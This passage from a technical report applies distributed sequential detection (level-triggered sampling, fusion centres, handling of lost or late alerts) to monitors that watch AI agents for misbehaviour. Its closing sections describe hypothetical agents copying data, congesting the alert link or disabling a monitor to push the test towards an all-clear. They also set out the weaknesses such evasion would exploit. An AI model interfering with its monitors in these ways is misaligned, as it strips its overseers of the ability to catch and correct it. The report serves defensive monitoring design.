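| Cut-off | Alerts under H0 | Alerts under H1 | Information kept under H0 | Information kept under H1 |
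|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 99.2% | 64% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | 51% | 51% |
| 2.4 | 0.8% | 73% | 28% | 64% |

With the high cut-off, an alert multiplies the likelihood ratio by 89, and a misbehaving agent triggers an alert in most windows. Silence is much weaker evidence, so harmless agents take longer to clear. With the low cut-off, a misbehaving agent almost always triggers an alert, so a silent window divides the likelihood ratio by 89. A harmless agent triggers no alert in 73% of windows. Alerts are much weaker evidence at this cut-off, so misbehaving agents take longer to flag.

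The two choices are closer for smaller shifts. If the shift is 0.76 standard deviations, as the running example implies for Gaussian scores, the best cut-off under H1 is about 0.6. A monitor with this cut-off alerts on 27% of ordinary windows and 57% of misbehaving ones, and it keeps 64% of the information under H1 and 59% under H0. Each monitor then contributes 13 times as much evidence per window under H1 as with the original cut-off. Twenty of them would catch a misbehaving agent in two or three windows on average, compared with 28 for the original design.

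A threshold near the middle of the scores produces many more alerts. Across the twenty monitors, a harmless agent would trigger five or six per window, up from one every fifty windows. Software at the fusion centre can handle that easily, but a team of human reviewers cannot, and companies often set alert thresholds with reviewers in mind. A threshold that makes alerts as rare as those from OpenAI's monitor is sensible if a person must read each case, or if the problem shows as an extreme score. But it would discard nearly all the information that a sequential test could use to detect slight, persistent changes. A threshold near the middle also has a weakness, because the test then relies on modest differences in everyday scores, which a change of users or software can also cause.

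Unreliable links are another reason to lower the threshold. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) found that the best one-bit threshold falls as the link's error rate rises.

To settle the conflict between H0 and H1, the developer needs to weigh delays under the two hypotheses. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection*, derive a simple formula for doing so. Let π0 and π1 be the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and D0 and D1 the information per window that the bit carries under each. When observations are cheap compared with errors, the total expected cost of the best test is proportional to

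G = π0/D0 + π1/D1,

so the best fixed cut-off is the one with the smallest G. If only one agent in a million misbehaves, the first term dominates and the formula favours the low cut-off, which clears harmless agents quickly. However, it charges the same price for every window, whoever is being watched. A window in which an agent is copying passwords costs far more than a window spent watching a harmless one. If it costs a million times as much, the developer should multiply π1 by a million, and the two terms become comparable.

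Choosing which bits to send brings back the trade-off that Wald and Wolfowitz had removed, because it requires estimating how common misbehaviour is and judging how harmful each kind of delay is.

### Why a monitor should threshold the likelihood ratio

So far the monitor has alerted on high scores. A more general rule is to alert when the likelihood ratio of the score is high. *Extremal properties of likelihood-ratio quantizers* (Tsitsiklis, 1989) proves that some rule of this form maximises the Kullback-Leibler information. For one-bit alerts, this follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If a fixed share of ordinary windows may trigger an alert, the alert probability under H1 is largest when the monitor alerts on the scores with the highest likelihood ratios. This widens the gap between the alert probabilities under the two hypotheses, which increases the information under both.

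If the score is Gaussian and the problem shifts it upwards, a higher score always has a higher likelihood ratio, so an ordinary cut-off is already a likelihood-ratio threshold. The same holds if the score is a well-calibrated probability of the problem. An ordinary cut-off is no longer a likelihood-ratio threshold when the problem makes the score more variable without changing its average. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) shows that a one-bit alert with a central cut-off keeps 64% of the information about a small shift but none about a small symmetric widening. The widening still leaves half the scores above the cut-off, so the alert probability stays at 50%.

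Moving the cut-off helps somewhat. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) found that the best one-bit cut-off for a change of scale lies away from the centre but still performs poorly. For a normal distribution, it lies about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean and keeps 30% of the information. The likelihood ratio for a widening is high in both tails, so it is better to alert on any score more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. This rule still uses one bit and keeps 65% of the information.

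With many monitors and a sequential test at the end, the same form of rule remains optimal, but finding the thresholds becomes much harder. Veeravalli's doctoral thesis sets out five versions of the problem, which differ in the sensors' memory and in whether they receive feedback from the fusion centre. The fixed cut-off belongs to the version with no memory and no feedback. If every rule is fixed except the one that a single monitor uses in a single window, the expected final loss from sending either message is a weighted sum of the loss under H0 and the loss under H1. The weights are the probabilities of the two hypotheses given the current score. Choosing the message with the lower expected loss therefore amounts to comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Each threshold depends on all the others, and the resulting equations are almost impossible to solve numerically, even over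 short periods.

The proof of Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem avoided this problem because the decision maker needed only one number, the current probability of H0. A monitor without feedback doesn't have that number. In *Decentralized Sequential Detection with a Fusion Center Performing the Sequential Test*, Veeravalli, Basar and Poor (1993) solved a version in which the fusion centre sends all past alerts back to every monitor. Each monitor can then compute the same probability of H0 and use it to set its threshold. The thresholds change as evidence comes in, but the rule that links them to the probability stays the same.

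### Why one unchanging rule need not be optimal

A constant threshold is not always optimal for monitors without feedback. Veeravalli and his co-authors had conjectured that it was, which seemed plausible because the scores have the same distribution in every window and the monitor learns nothing that could justify a change. Nguyen and colleagues disproved the conjecture with an example in which a score has only three possible values. Under H0, the low, middle and high values have probabilities 0.8, 0.1999 and 0.0001. Under H1, each has probability 1/3.

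| The monitor alerts on | Alerts under H0 | Alerts under H1 | Information under H0 | Information under H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (full score) | | | 0.597 | 2.583 |
| middle or high | 20% | 67% | 0.460 | 0.511 |
| high only | 0.01% | 33% | 0.405 | 2.434 |
| middle only | 20% | 33% | 0.044 | 0.049 |

Alerting on the middle value alone is far worse than the other two rules, and it is not a likelihood-ratio threshold. Alerting only on the high value keeps 94% of the information under H1, even though it triggers an alert in just one ordinary window in 10,000. Under H0, alerting on both the middle and high values keeps more information. Neither of these two rules is best under both hypotheses because Kullback-Leibler information is asymmetric, so a change of rule can raise the information under one hypothesis while lowering it under the other.

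A monitor can exploit this by alternating between the two rules on a schedule shared with the fusion centre. The information per window is then the average of the two rules' figures under each hypothesis. G adds reciprocals of these figures, and the reciprocal of an average is smaller than the average of the reciprocals. So at the prior where the two fixed rules have the same G, alternating gives a lower G. In the example this prior is π1 = 16%, and alternating lowers G by 4%. Alternating beats both fixed rules for π1 between about 10% and 37%, as long as the penalty for each observation is small.

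Nguyen and colleagues also computed one case exactly, with π1 = 8% and penalties of 0.01 per observation and 1 per error. Alerting on the middle and high values gives a total penalty of 0.0567, and alerting on the high value alone gives 0.0532. Using the wider rule in the first window and the narrower one afterwards gives 0.0528, less than 1% below the narrower rule alone. Choosing a rule at random in each window is no substitute for a schedule, because the fusion centre would not know which rule had produced a given bit, and the bit would be weaker evidence.

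In a system with twenty monitors, giving ten of them one rule and ten the other produces the same average without a schedule. Nguyen and colleagues show that alternating still gives a small gain in this case, because the ideal split may not assign a whole number of monitors to each rule.

Their proof covers only a finite set of possible rules. When intermediate cut-offs are available, a single one can do better than a mixture. For the Gaussian score that shifts by three standard deviations, alternating between cut-offs of 0.6 and 2.4 would keep 46% of the information under each hypothesis, while a constant cut-off of 1.5 keeps 51%. The three-valued score has no such intermediate cut-off. Monitors that sort activity into a few severity levels are closer to the three-valued case, so a mixture of rules is most likely to help with those monitors.

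The gain from varying the rules is also limited, at least when the number of samples is fixed in advance. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) proves that a test that applies the same fixed rule to every sample needs at most about four times as many samples as one whose rules adapt to all earlier messages. That is much less than the factor of 88 that can be lost to a badly placed cut-off.

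## Alerts sent only when evidence has built up

With a fixed cut-off, each bit reflects a single window and, for a Gaussian score with a shift of ordinary size, carries at most about two thirds of the information in the score. A monitor with memory can do better by adding up its evidence over many windows and sending a bit only when the total has moved far enough.

Engineers call this level-triggered sampling. Each monitor keeps its own running log-likelihood ratio and follows four steps.

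1. Start the running total at zero.
2. After each window, add the log-likelihood ratio of that window's score.
3. If the total is at or above a level Delta, send a 1. If it is at or below −Delta, send a 0. Otherwise send nothing and return to step 2.
4. After sending a bit, return to step 1.

Each monitor therefore runs a small SPRT repeatedly, and each bit it sends shows which boundary the latest test reached. The fusion centre adds a fixed amount to its own total for every 1, subtracts a fixed amount for every 0, and stops when the total leaves the interval set by the error budget. A window without a bit leaves the total unchanged, whereas with fixed cut-offs it counted slightly in the agent's favour. This scheme is called the decentralised SPRT, or D-SPRT. Fellouris and Moustakides credit it to Hussain, who did not prove that it was efficient.

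The fixed amount is the log-likelihood ratio of the bit itself. By the same argument that gave the SPRT's boundaries, a 1 has a log-likelihood ratio of at least Delta, and usually somewhat more because of overshoot. A developer can find the actual value beforehand by simulating the monitor under each hypothesis and counting the 1s and 0s it sends.

### Two monitors over seven windows

In this example, two monitors produce Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 under H0 and 1 under H1. The log-likelihood ratio of a score is then the score minus 0.5, so a score of 1.4 adds 0.9. Delta is 2, and the fusion centre has the same boundaries as before, 6.90 and −4.60.

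At this Delta, about 93% of bits point to the correct hypothesis. A 1 is therefore about 13 times as probable under H1 as under H0, so it adds 2.6 to the fusion centre's total. If the monitors' totals never overshot, 88% of bits would be correct and each would change the fusion centre's total by exactly 2.

| Window | Monitor A's total | Monitor B's total | Bit sent | Fusion centre's total | Total from full scores |
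|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −1.3 | | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −0.6 | A sends 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | B sends 1 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | A sends 1 | 7.7 | 8.2 |

The fusion centre raises the alarm in window 7, after receiving three bits. A centralised SPRT, which receives every score in full, would have raised it in window 6. The fusion centre is late because the two monitors still have a combined 2.8 units of unsent evidence in window 6.

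Every bit moves the total by the same amount, so the fusion centre only has to count 1s and 0s. It raises the alarm when the 1s lead by three and gives the all-clear when the 0s lead by two. This gives a false-alarm probability of about 0.04% and a miss probability of about 0.6%, within the budget of 0.1% and 1%. Raising the alarm at a lead of two would be faster, but the false-alarm probability would be about 0.6%, which is over budget. The lead is always a whole number, so there is no option between two and three. *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Based on Level-triggered Sampling* (Yilmaz, Moustakides and Wang, 2011) points out that one-bit messages always restrict a test to a discrete set of error rates in this way.

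The developer can avoid this by changing Delta. When Delta is about 1.7, each bit is worth 2.3, and leads of three and two use up the budget almost exactly. On average, the test then takes roughly seven and a half windows and fewer than four bits to catch a misbehaving agent, while the centralised SPRT takes about seven windows. Two monitors with the best fixed cut-off, each sending a bit in every window, would take about eleven windows and 22 bits.

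### When the bit reports the evidence exactly

If a monitor could observe its evidence continuously, and the evidence moved without jumps, the total would reach Delta exactly, so each bit would give the fusion centre the exact change in that monitor's evidence. The fusion centre would be missing only the evidence that each monitor had not yet sent.

Fellouris and Moustakides use this to bound the delay. The gap between the fusion centre's total and the true total is at most C, which they take to be the sum of the upper and lower levels over all monitors. For two monitors with a Delta of 2, C is 8. The fusion centre can keep false alarms within alpha using a boundary no higher than |log alpha| + C. Its total can jump past that boundary by at most C, and the true total can be at most C higher still. The test therefore stops with no more than |log alpha| + 3C units of evidence. The centralised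 SPRT needs about |log alpha|, so the difference is at most 3C, however small alpha is.

They call a test with this property order-2 asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its average delay and that of the best centralised test stays bounded as alpha and beta go to zero. Order-1 optimality requires only that the ratio of the two delays tends to 1. Yilmaz and colleagues stress that this result is more common but much weaker, because the gap can still grow without limit. For example, if a test takes 110 windows where the best takes 100, and 10,100 where the best takes 10,000, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.01 while the gap grows from 10 windows to 100. Under order-3 optimality, which is extremely rare, the gap goes to zero.

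The bound limits how large the gap can grow, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap is small compared with the delays that matter in practice. In the two-monitor example, 3C is 24, more than three times the 6.9 units that an alpha of 0.001 requires.

### How overshoot adds up

Real monitors score activity in steps, so their totals jump past Delta. In the table, monitor A's second bit left out an overshoot of 0.9. The fusion centre includes the average overshoot in the value of each bit, but it doesn't receive the individual overshoots, so the gap between its total and the true total can grow without limit as more bits arrive.

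The size of this effect depends on theta, the largest average overshoot over all monitors and both hypotheses. Reaching a decision takes about |log alpha|/Delta bits, each of which leaves out an amount of order theta, so small values of Delta let the errors pile up. Large values mean that monitors report rarely and hold back more evidence, which costs a further amount of order Delta. Dividing both by |log alpha|, Fellouris and Moustakides find that the extra delay, as a fraction of the centralised SPRT's delay, is at most of the order of

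theta/Delta + Delta/|log alpha|.

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens when Delta = √(theta·|log alpha|). If theta stays fixed while the error budget shrinks, the best Delta grows like √|log alpha| and the fractional loss falls like 1/√|log alpha|. The D-SPRT is therefore order-1 optimal, but with one-bit messages it is no longer guaranteed to be order-2 optimal.

If the monitors score shorter stretches of activity, each score carries less evidence and the overshoot is smaller. Delta can then stay constant, and the gap stays bounded, as long as theta shrinks at least as fast as 1/|log alpha|. For example, cutting alpha from one in a thousand to one in a million only requires halving the overshoot. For an AI monitor, this could mean scoring every tool call instead of every session, if the evidence in a session accumulates call by call.

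### Simulations with two sensors

Fellouris and Moustakides used simulations to compare the D-SPRT with a test from Mei's *Asymptotic Optimality Theory for Decentralized Sequential Hypothesis Testing in Sensor Networks* (2008). Mei's test was the first asymptotically optimal Bayesian test for sensors with full access to their past observations, and it matches the best centralised test in the order-1 sense. In the simulations, it used observations taken at regular intervals.

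Each of two sensors observed continuous random noise with no drift under H0 and a drift of 1 under H1. With a Delta of 2, a sensor sent a bit every 3.05 units of time on average, so the other tests received observations at that interval. The D-SPRT's distance from the best possible performance stayed bounded as the error rates fell, while Mei's test slowly diverged. Although its sensors sent only one bit at a time, when enough evidence had built up, the D-SPRT also clearly beat a centralised SPRT that received the sensors' exact evidence at the regular interval.

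In a second experiment, the sensors themselves could observe only at intervals of 1 or 0.1. The D-SPRT performed markedly better at the finer interval, while the centralised SPRT and Mei's test hardly changed. The D-SPRT's traffic did not increase, because its sensors still had to gather the same amount of evidence before sending each bit, but the other two schemes sent ten times as many messages. A Delta of 2 performed better than a Delta of 1 only at the lower error rates, as expected from the bound. A given Delta is best when alpha is roughly e^(−Delta²/theta), so stricter error limits require a larger Delta.

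Yilmaz and colleagues ran similar experiments on radio receivers that check whether a frequency band is in use. They compared one-bit level-triggered sampling with a scheme that reported its evidence after every four observations. At the error rates that single bits can reach, level-triggered sampling performed better, even when the other scheme's reports had unlimited precision. At a fixed error rate, the one-bit scheme performed better once there were more than three receivers.

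### What the limit says about an alpha of 0.001

These theorems describe the limit as the error budget alpha goes to zero, but 1/√|log alpha| shrinks slowly. It is 0.38 at an alpha of 0.001, where |log alpha| is 6.9, and 0.27 at an alpha of one in a million. Reducing it to 0.1 requires an alpha of about 10^(−44), far below the chance that the monitoring software fails. The bound also has unspecified constants in front of both terms. If they were all 1, the bound with the best Delta would still allow a delay 76% longer than the centralised SPRT's at an alpha of 0.001 and a theta of 1.

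The bound also greatly overstates the loss from overshoot. With Gaussian scores that shift by one standard deviation and a Delta of 2, the average overshoot is about 0.7, so theta/Delta is about 0.36. But each bit keeps about 95% of the information the monitor gathered before sending it, so overshoot lengthens a long test by only about 5%. The rest of the loss at moderate budgets comes from evidence that monitors have not yet sent and from error rates that don't quite fit the budget.

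The theorem therefore predicts performance poorly at the budgets a developer would choose, and it can err in either direction. It still supports the general design and explains why Delta should be neither very small nor very large. A developer should choose Delta by simulating the complete system at the intended alpha and beta, including the whole-number effects that the limit leaves out.

### Recovering the overshoot

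A simple fix keeps the messages at one bit. In *Cooperative Change Detection for Online Power Quality Monitoring* (Li and Wang, 2014), each meter on an electricity grid carries its overshoot into the next count. After sending a 1, the meter subtracts Delta from its total instead of resetting the total to zero. In the two-monitor example, monitor A would start window 4 with a total of 0.1 and window 8 with a total of 1.0. The fusion centre treats each bit as worth exactly Delta, so it needs new boundaries, but errors no longer accumulate because every overshoot counts towards a later bit.

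As long as no single window moves a monitor's total by more than Delta, the unsent part of that total always stays below Delta. The fusion centre's error is then bounded, as it is with continuous observation, and the same argument bounds the extra delay. For independent windows, this gives order-2 optimality with one bit per message. Li and Wang applied the method to a different task, detecting when a disturbance begins, and in their simulations it performed nearly as well as a system with access to every reading.

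The sensor can also send the overshoot along with the bit. Yilmaz and colleagues divide the range of possible overshoots into equal steps, and the sensor rounds at random to one end of the step, with probabilities chosen so that rounding does not inflate the likelihood ratio on average. Keeping the extra delay bounded requires more bits as the allowed error probability alpha shrinks, but the number of bits grows only like log |log alpha|. With a message every four observations, their formula gives about two bits per message at an alpha of 0.001 and between three and four at one in ten billion.

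Yilmaz and Wang (2013), in *Sequential Distributed Detection in Energy-Constrained Wireless Sensor Networks*, encode the same information in the time of sending. They divide each window into N slots. When a sensor's total crosses Delta or −Delta, the sensor waits for a number of slots proportional to the overshoot and then sends a single pulse. The fusion centre works out the overshoot from the delay. With two sensors, using 16 slots gave results close to those with unlimited precision. For order-2 optimality, N has to grow at least as fast as |log alpha|.

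The method assumes a clock shared by all sensors, a known maximum overshoot and a fusion centre that can time each pulse to within half a slot. With one-minute windows and 16 slots, an alert would have to arrive within 1.9 seconds of its expected time, which a busy network cannot always ensure. Yilmaz and Wang designed the method for battery-powered sensors, where every pulse uses scarce energy, but an AI monitor on a company network does not have that limit. The addressing on each message already takes far more than a few bits, so including the overshoot in the message is simpler and adds little to its length.

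### When the problem can take many forms

The methods so far require the exact distribution of each monitor's scores under H1. But a developer may know only that the problem raises scores by 0.5 to 3 standard deviations. Li and colleagues extend level-triggered sampling to such ranges. Each monitor finds the value in the H1 range that best fits its scores since its last bit, and does the same for H0. It then takes the log of the ratio of the H1 likelihood to the H0 likelihood at those values. It sends a 1 if this crosses an upper level a, or a 0 if it crosses a lower level −b, then discards those scores and starts again.

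The fusion centre should ideally use the log-likelihood ratio of each bit, but this depends on the unknown values in a way that is hard to compute. Li and colleagues replace the ratio with *a* when the bit is 1 and −*b* when it is 0, an approximation that becomes accurate as the levels grow. They prove order-1 optimality for every value in either range, provided that the monitors' levels go to infinity and the fusion centre's boundaries grow even faster. The two ranges must also be clearly separated, so the guarantee does not cover an agent whose behaviour falls between them.

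These conditions are harder to meet at moderate error budgets than those for two exact hypotheses. Before sending each bit, a monitor needs enough scores to estimate the size of the shift, which requires a high level, but the fusion centre should also receive many bits before it decides. It is hard to do both with a boundary of 6.9.

The 2013 paper *Unstructured sequential testing in sensor networks* handles a different kind of uncertainty, about which sensors the signal affects. Its test is also asymptotically optimal, even though the sensors send very little.

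### What a monitor has to supply

Level-triggered sampling is much more demanding than a fixed cut-off because the monitor needs a log-likelihood ratio for each window, and a language model's suspicion score is not one. If a model rates each window from 0 to 100, the running total never falls, so any agent would eventually trigger a 1. Log-likelihood ratios are negative for windows where behaviour looks ordinary, which lowers the total. To convert ratings into log-likelihood ratios, the developer has to estimate how often each rating occurs under H0 and under H1.

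If this conversion doubles every log-likelihood ratio, the monitor sends its bits too early and each carries less evidence, but the fusion centre can still weight them correctly from how often they occur under each hypothesis. A constant error in the ratio does more harm because it accumulates from window to window. With Gaussian scores, a harmless agent's total drifts upwards once the agent's average score rises by more than half the shift that the monitor assumes for H1, and the monitor then sends mostly 1s. In the running example with twenty monitors, the rise needed for this is 0.38 standard deviations.

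Repeated evidence causes a similar problem, because a monitor that ignores the dependence between its successive observations may send several 1s about a single repeated event. Yilmaz and colleagues define the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation given the sensor's earlier ones, so their scheme can in principle handle this dependence.

Storing the accumulated evidence takes little memory, since each monitor keeps only one number for each agent it watches. A language model called afresh for every window does not retain that number between calls, so the surrounding software has to store it. If the software restarts and loses the number, it loses all the evidence gathered since the monitor last sent a bit.

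Level-triggered sampling also makes monitors regularly send 0s about harmless agents. In the twenty-monitor example with Gaussian scores, Delta must be about 6 to limit the monitors to a combined total of one bit per window. Reducing that to one bit every 50 windows, as with the original fixed cut-off, would require a Delta of nearly 300, and a single bit would then carry far more evidence than the whole decision needs. Software therefore has to receive the bits, and human reviewers see only the fusion centre's alarms.

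## Lost, corrupted and late alerts

This report has so far assumed that every bit reaches the fusion centre intact and in the window in which the monitor sent it. Real links drop, delay and sometimes corrupt messages, and monitors can fail. How much harm a fault does depends mostly on whether the fusion centre can detect it.

### Erased bits and flipped bits

Yilmaz, Moustakides and Wang (2012), in *Channel-aware Decentralized Detection via Level-triggered Sampling*, add unreliable links to the scheme in which a monitor sends the fusion centre a 1 or a 0 once its own evidence has moved far enough. In their simplest model, the erasure channel, each bit is lost with probability ε and otherwise arrives intact. The loss is equally likely for a 1 and a 0 and under both hypotheses, so ε cancels out of the likelihood ratio of any bit that arrives. In the earlier example with two monitors, 93% of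 bits point to the correct hypothesis, so each bit that arrives moves the total by log(0.93/0.07) = 2.59, whether the link loses 1% of the bits or half of them. Evidence just arrives more slowly when more bits are lost.

In the binary symmetric channel, every bit arrives but the link flips it with probability ε. Suppose the monitor itself sends the wrong bit with probability e. The fusion centre receives a wrong bit if the monitor is wrong and the link is right, or the monitor is right and the link is wrong. The effective error rate is therefore

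e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε = (1 − 2ε)e + ε.

When a monitor has different error rates under H0 and H1, the same formula applies to each rate. With e = 0.07 and ε = 0.1, the effective rate is 0.156, and the weight of each bit falls from 2.59 to log(0.844/0.156) = 1.69. Gathering more evidence before sending can't make up for this loss, because a bit's weight can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 here. The fusion centre has to know ε to weight the bits correctly, unlike with erasures.

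Yilmaz and colleagues show that, as the error budget shrinks, the average delay under H1 is |log alpha| divided by the information that reaches the fusion centre per window, plus a bounded amount. If all links have the same erasure probability ε, erasure multiplies the information by 1 − ε and therefore the delay by 1/(1 − ε). Losing 10% of the bits makes a long test 11% longer, while flipping 10% of them makes it 92% longer because the average information per bit falls from 2.22 to 1.16.

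Flips do far more harm when alerts are rare and come from a fixed cut-off. If each of the twenty monitors sent a 0 or a 1 in every window and the link flipped 1% of these bits, most of the 1s received from a harmless agent's monitors would be flipped 0s. An alert would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 10, and the test would take almost five times as long. Computer networks largely avoid this by attaching a checksum to each message and discarding any that fail, which turns a flip into an erasure.

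The other three models in the paper are for radio links, one with constant signal strength and two with randomly varying strength. In these models the fusion centre receives a noisy signal and can give a clear signal more weight than an ambiguous one. In simulations with two sensors and a target error rate of 1%, this weighting method always met the target. A simpler method, which decoded each bit first and allowed for the decoder's error rate, also met the target but took considerably longer to decide. A method that treated the decoded bits as certain missed the target badly when the noise was strong.

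On such a link, the fusion centre may not know when a sensor has transmitted, so in every window it has to weigh whether the sensor sent a 1, a 0 or nothing. Yilmaz and colleagues set the probability of a message to one over the average interval between messages. In their simulations, this rule performed almost as well as one given the transmission times, provided the signals were strong enough. They also suggest that the fusion centre first check for a message, using a threshold so strict that noise almost never passes, and weigh the bit only if the check succeeds. Messages that fail the check are lost, so the link again behaves like an erasure channel.

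Level-triggered sampling also tolerates undetected losses well, because the fusion centre's total stays the same whether the monitor sent nothing or the link lost the bit.

### When a lost alert looks like silence

With a fixed cut-off, silence is evidence, so an unnoticed loss can mislead the test as well as slow it. Xu, Mo and Xie (2018), in *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule*, study the same ambiguity in a harder problem, where an estimator tracks a changing system from a sensor that mostly transmits unusual readings. Silence suggests an ordinary reading, unless the link lost the message. The exact estimator has to account for every possible history of losses, and the number of histories doubles at each step, to over a million after twenty. A test between two hypotheses with independent windows and independent losses avoids this because it only needs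 the probability that an alert arrives, which is the original alert probability multiplied by 1 − ε.

Suppose the links in the twenty-monitor example lose 20% of alerts. The probability of receiving an alert from one monitor in one window falls from 0.001 to 0.0008 under H0 and from 0.01 to 0.008 under H1. The ratio is still 10, so an alert keeps its weight of 2.303. Silence becomes weaker evidence, so its weight should change from −0.00905 to log(0.992/0.9992) = −0.00723. The table compares a fusion centre that makes this correction with one that keeps the old weights. The averages and error rates use Wald's approximation, and the last two rows are exact.

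| | No loss | 20% loss, modelled | 20% loss, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per monitor-window under H1 | 0.01407 | 0.01125 | 0.00944 |
| Average windows under H1 | 24.1 | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Average windows under H0 | 34.1 | 42.7 | 31.9 |
| Miss probability | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| False-alarm probability | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Silent windows needed for an all-clear | 26 | 32 | 26 |
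| Chance of that much silence from the start under H1 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Modelling the loss makes the test 25% longer under H1 and keeps the error rates within budget. Ignoring the loss cuts the average gain by a third, so the total takes 49% longer to rise by the same amount. The average run is only 42% longer because more runs end early in a wrong all-clear. The probability of a miss from unbroken silence at the start is now 1.5%, which alone exceeds the 1% budget for all misses.

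A developer might not notice this fault, because it improves the figures that are easiest to observe. False alarms become rarer, and the test clears harmless agents sooner. But misses increase, and developers find those errors the hardest to measure.

Once the fusion centre models the loss, knowing exactly which reports the link had lost, silences included, would hardly speed up the test, because alerts are rare and nearly every silent window really was silent. Either way, the test is 25% longer than with no loss. Knowing which reports were lost helps more when alerts are common. With the lower cut-off from earlier, monitors alert on 27% of ordinary windows and 57% of misbehaving ones. A modelled 20% loss then makes the test 40% longer if losses look like silence and 25% longer if the fusion centre can recognise them.

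### Heartbeats and sequence numbers

The correction only works if the developer knows the loss rate and it stays constant. Regular reports remove both requirements. In *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018), every sensor reports at every step, so the fusion centre can detect which packets are missing and use the rest. A monitor that sends only alerts can provide the same information by also sending a heartbeat, a short message confirming that it is running and has nothing to report. If neither arrives, the fusion centre leaves that monitor out of the window's total.

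Heartbeats undo most of the reduction in traffic from sending only alerts. If each of the twenty monitors sent a heartbeat in every window, they would send 20 messages per window, a thousand times as many as the alerts they send about a harmless agent. A monitor that watches many agents can avoid much of this extra traffic by sending one heartbeat for all of them. That heartbeat should list the agents whose activity the monitor has scored. Otherwise, when the log feed for one agent breaks, the monitor will still seem to have found nothing to report about that agent.

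Sequence numbers add less overhead but reveal losses more slowly. If each alert carries a running count, the fusion centre can detect a gap when alert 7 follows alert 5, but only once alert 7 arrives. A monitor watching a misbehaving agent sends an alert about every 100 windows. If 20% of alerts are lost, the next one to get through takes 125 windows on average, and by then the test has usually finished.

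Including a running count of alerts in each heartbeat works much better. If each monitor sends a heartbeat every five windows, the fusion centre detects a lost alert after three or four windows on average, even if the link also drops 20% of heartbeats. It can then add the alert's full weight to the total, so the evidence is delayed briefly but not lost. This takes four messages per window across all the monitors.

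A monitor can also resend an alert until the fusion centre acknowledges it. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being lost, three attempts reduce the chance of losing the alert to 0.8%, and the extra traffic is small because alerts are rare. Acknowledgements can also be lost, which is why *Model-Based Event-Triggered Control over Lossy Networks* (2020) does not use them. A monitor that misses an acknowledgement will send the same alert twice, and a fusion centre that counts both copies adds 2.303 too much. Sequence numbers prevent this by identifying duplicates. However, resending does not help distinguish a monitor with nothing to report from one that has crashed.

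### Late and out-of-order alerts

A slow alert looks like a lost one until it arrives. *Delay Optimal Event Detection on Ad Hoc Wireless Sensor Networks* (Premkumar, Prasanthi and Kumar, 2011) studies sensors that share a radio channel, so that packets queue and can arrive out of order. It compares two ways of handling the delays when the goal is to detect a change as soon as possible after it happens.

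The fusion centre can wait until every reading from one sampling time has arrived and then process the batch as if it were new. The best stopping rule is then the same as without a network, and the average delay is the network delay plus the usual decision delay. Alternatively, the fusion centre can use each reading as soon as all earlier ones have arrived. It rolls its running statistic back to the time of the reading, updates it and recomputes forward to the present. This uses the data sooner, but the best threshold depends on the queues in the network. Premkumar and colleagues leave open the case where the fusion centre acts on readings out of order. They also find that sampling more often shortens the decision delay but lengthens the queues, so the fastest sampling rate is not always the best.

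Late alerts are easier to handle in an SPRT on independent windows, because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. A late alert needs only its window number for the fusion centre to replace the silence it had counted for that window. The remaining risk is that the test stops before the alert arrives.

Late alerts can invalidate an all-clear but not an alarm. If the fusion centre provisionally counts missing alerts as silence, its total can never be higher than the total with every alert included. It can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the provisional total reaches the alarm threshold. Before giving an all-clear, it has to wait until no more alerts can arrive from the windows it relies on. If alerts can be up to three windows late, harmless agents wait about 37 windows on average for an all-clear, instead of 34. An alarm is delayed only when the alerts it depends on are late.

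A slow monitor can make the wait much longer. OpenAI's monitor takes up to 30 minutes after a session ends, so an all-clear that relied on it would have to wait that long. Lost alerts never arrive, so the fusion centre also needs a time limit after which it treats a missing report as lost.

### Outages that are more likely when something is wrong

The 20% example assumes that the link loses each alert independently, but real losses often come in bursts. *Sensor Scheduling in Variance Based Event Triggered Estimation with Packet Drops* (2015) describes bursts using the probability that a working link fails in the next step and the probability that a failed link recovers. Suppose all twenty monitors share one link, which fails with probability 0.0125 per window and recovers with probability 0.05. It is down 20% of the time, as in the example, but an average outage lasts 20 windows. The chance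 that the link is down when the test starts and stays down for 26 windows is 5.5%. In that case, a fusion centre that treats the outage as silence gives the all-clear without having received any messages, so misses are at least five times as common as the budget allows.

With heartbeats, the fusion centre can pause the test during an outage. Pausing is correct if outages are equally likely under both hypotheses, but they may not be. An agent that copies large amounts of data can congest the network that carries the alerts, and one with access to company systems could shut down a monitor. If the link loses half of the alerts about a misbehaving agent and the fusion centre does not account for the loss, the miss probability rises from 1% to about 31% by Wald's approximation. If the link loses more than about 61% of them, the total drifts towards the all-clear even though the agent is misbehaving.

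An outage that is more likely under H1 is evidence for H1. If outages began in one window in 1,000 under H0 and one in 100 under H1, the start of an outage would add ln 10 = 2.303 to the log-likelihood ratio, as much as an alert. If recovery were equally likely under both hypotheses, the outage's length would add nothing, so a ten-window outage would count only once.

The probability of an outage under H1 is hard to estimate, since developers have few examples of agents that interfere with their own monitoring. Giving outages no weight avoids guessing this probability, but then the test never ends for an agent that blocks every message, so the agent is never flagged. A separate rule should cover this case, for example by suspending any agent that has gone unmonitored for more than a few windows.

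### Stuck and dishonest monitors

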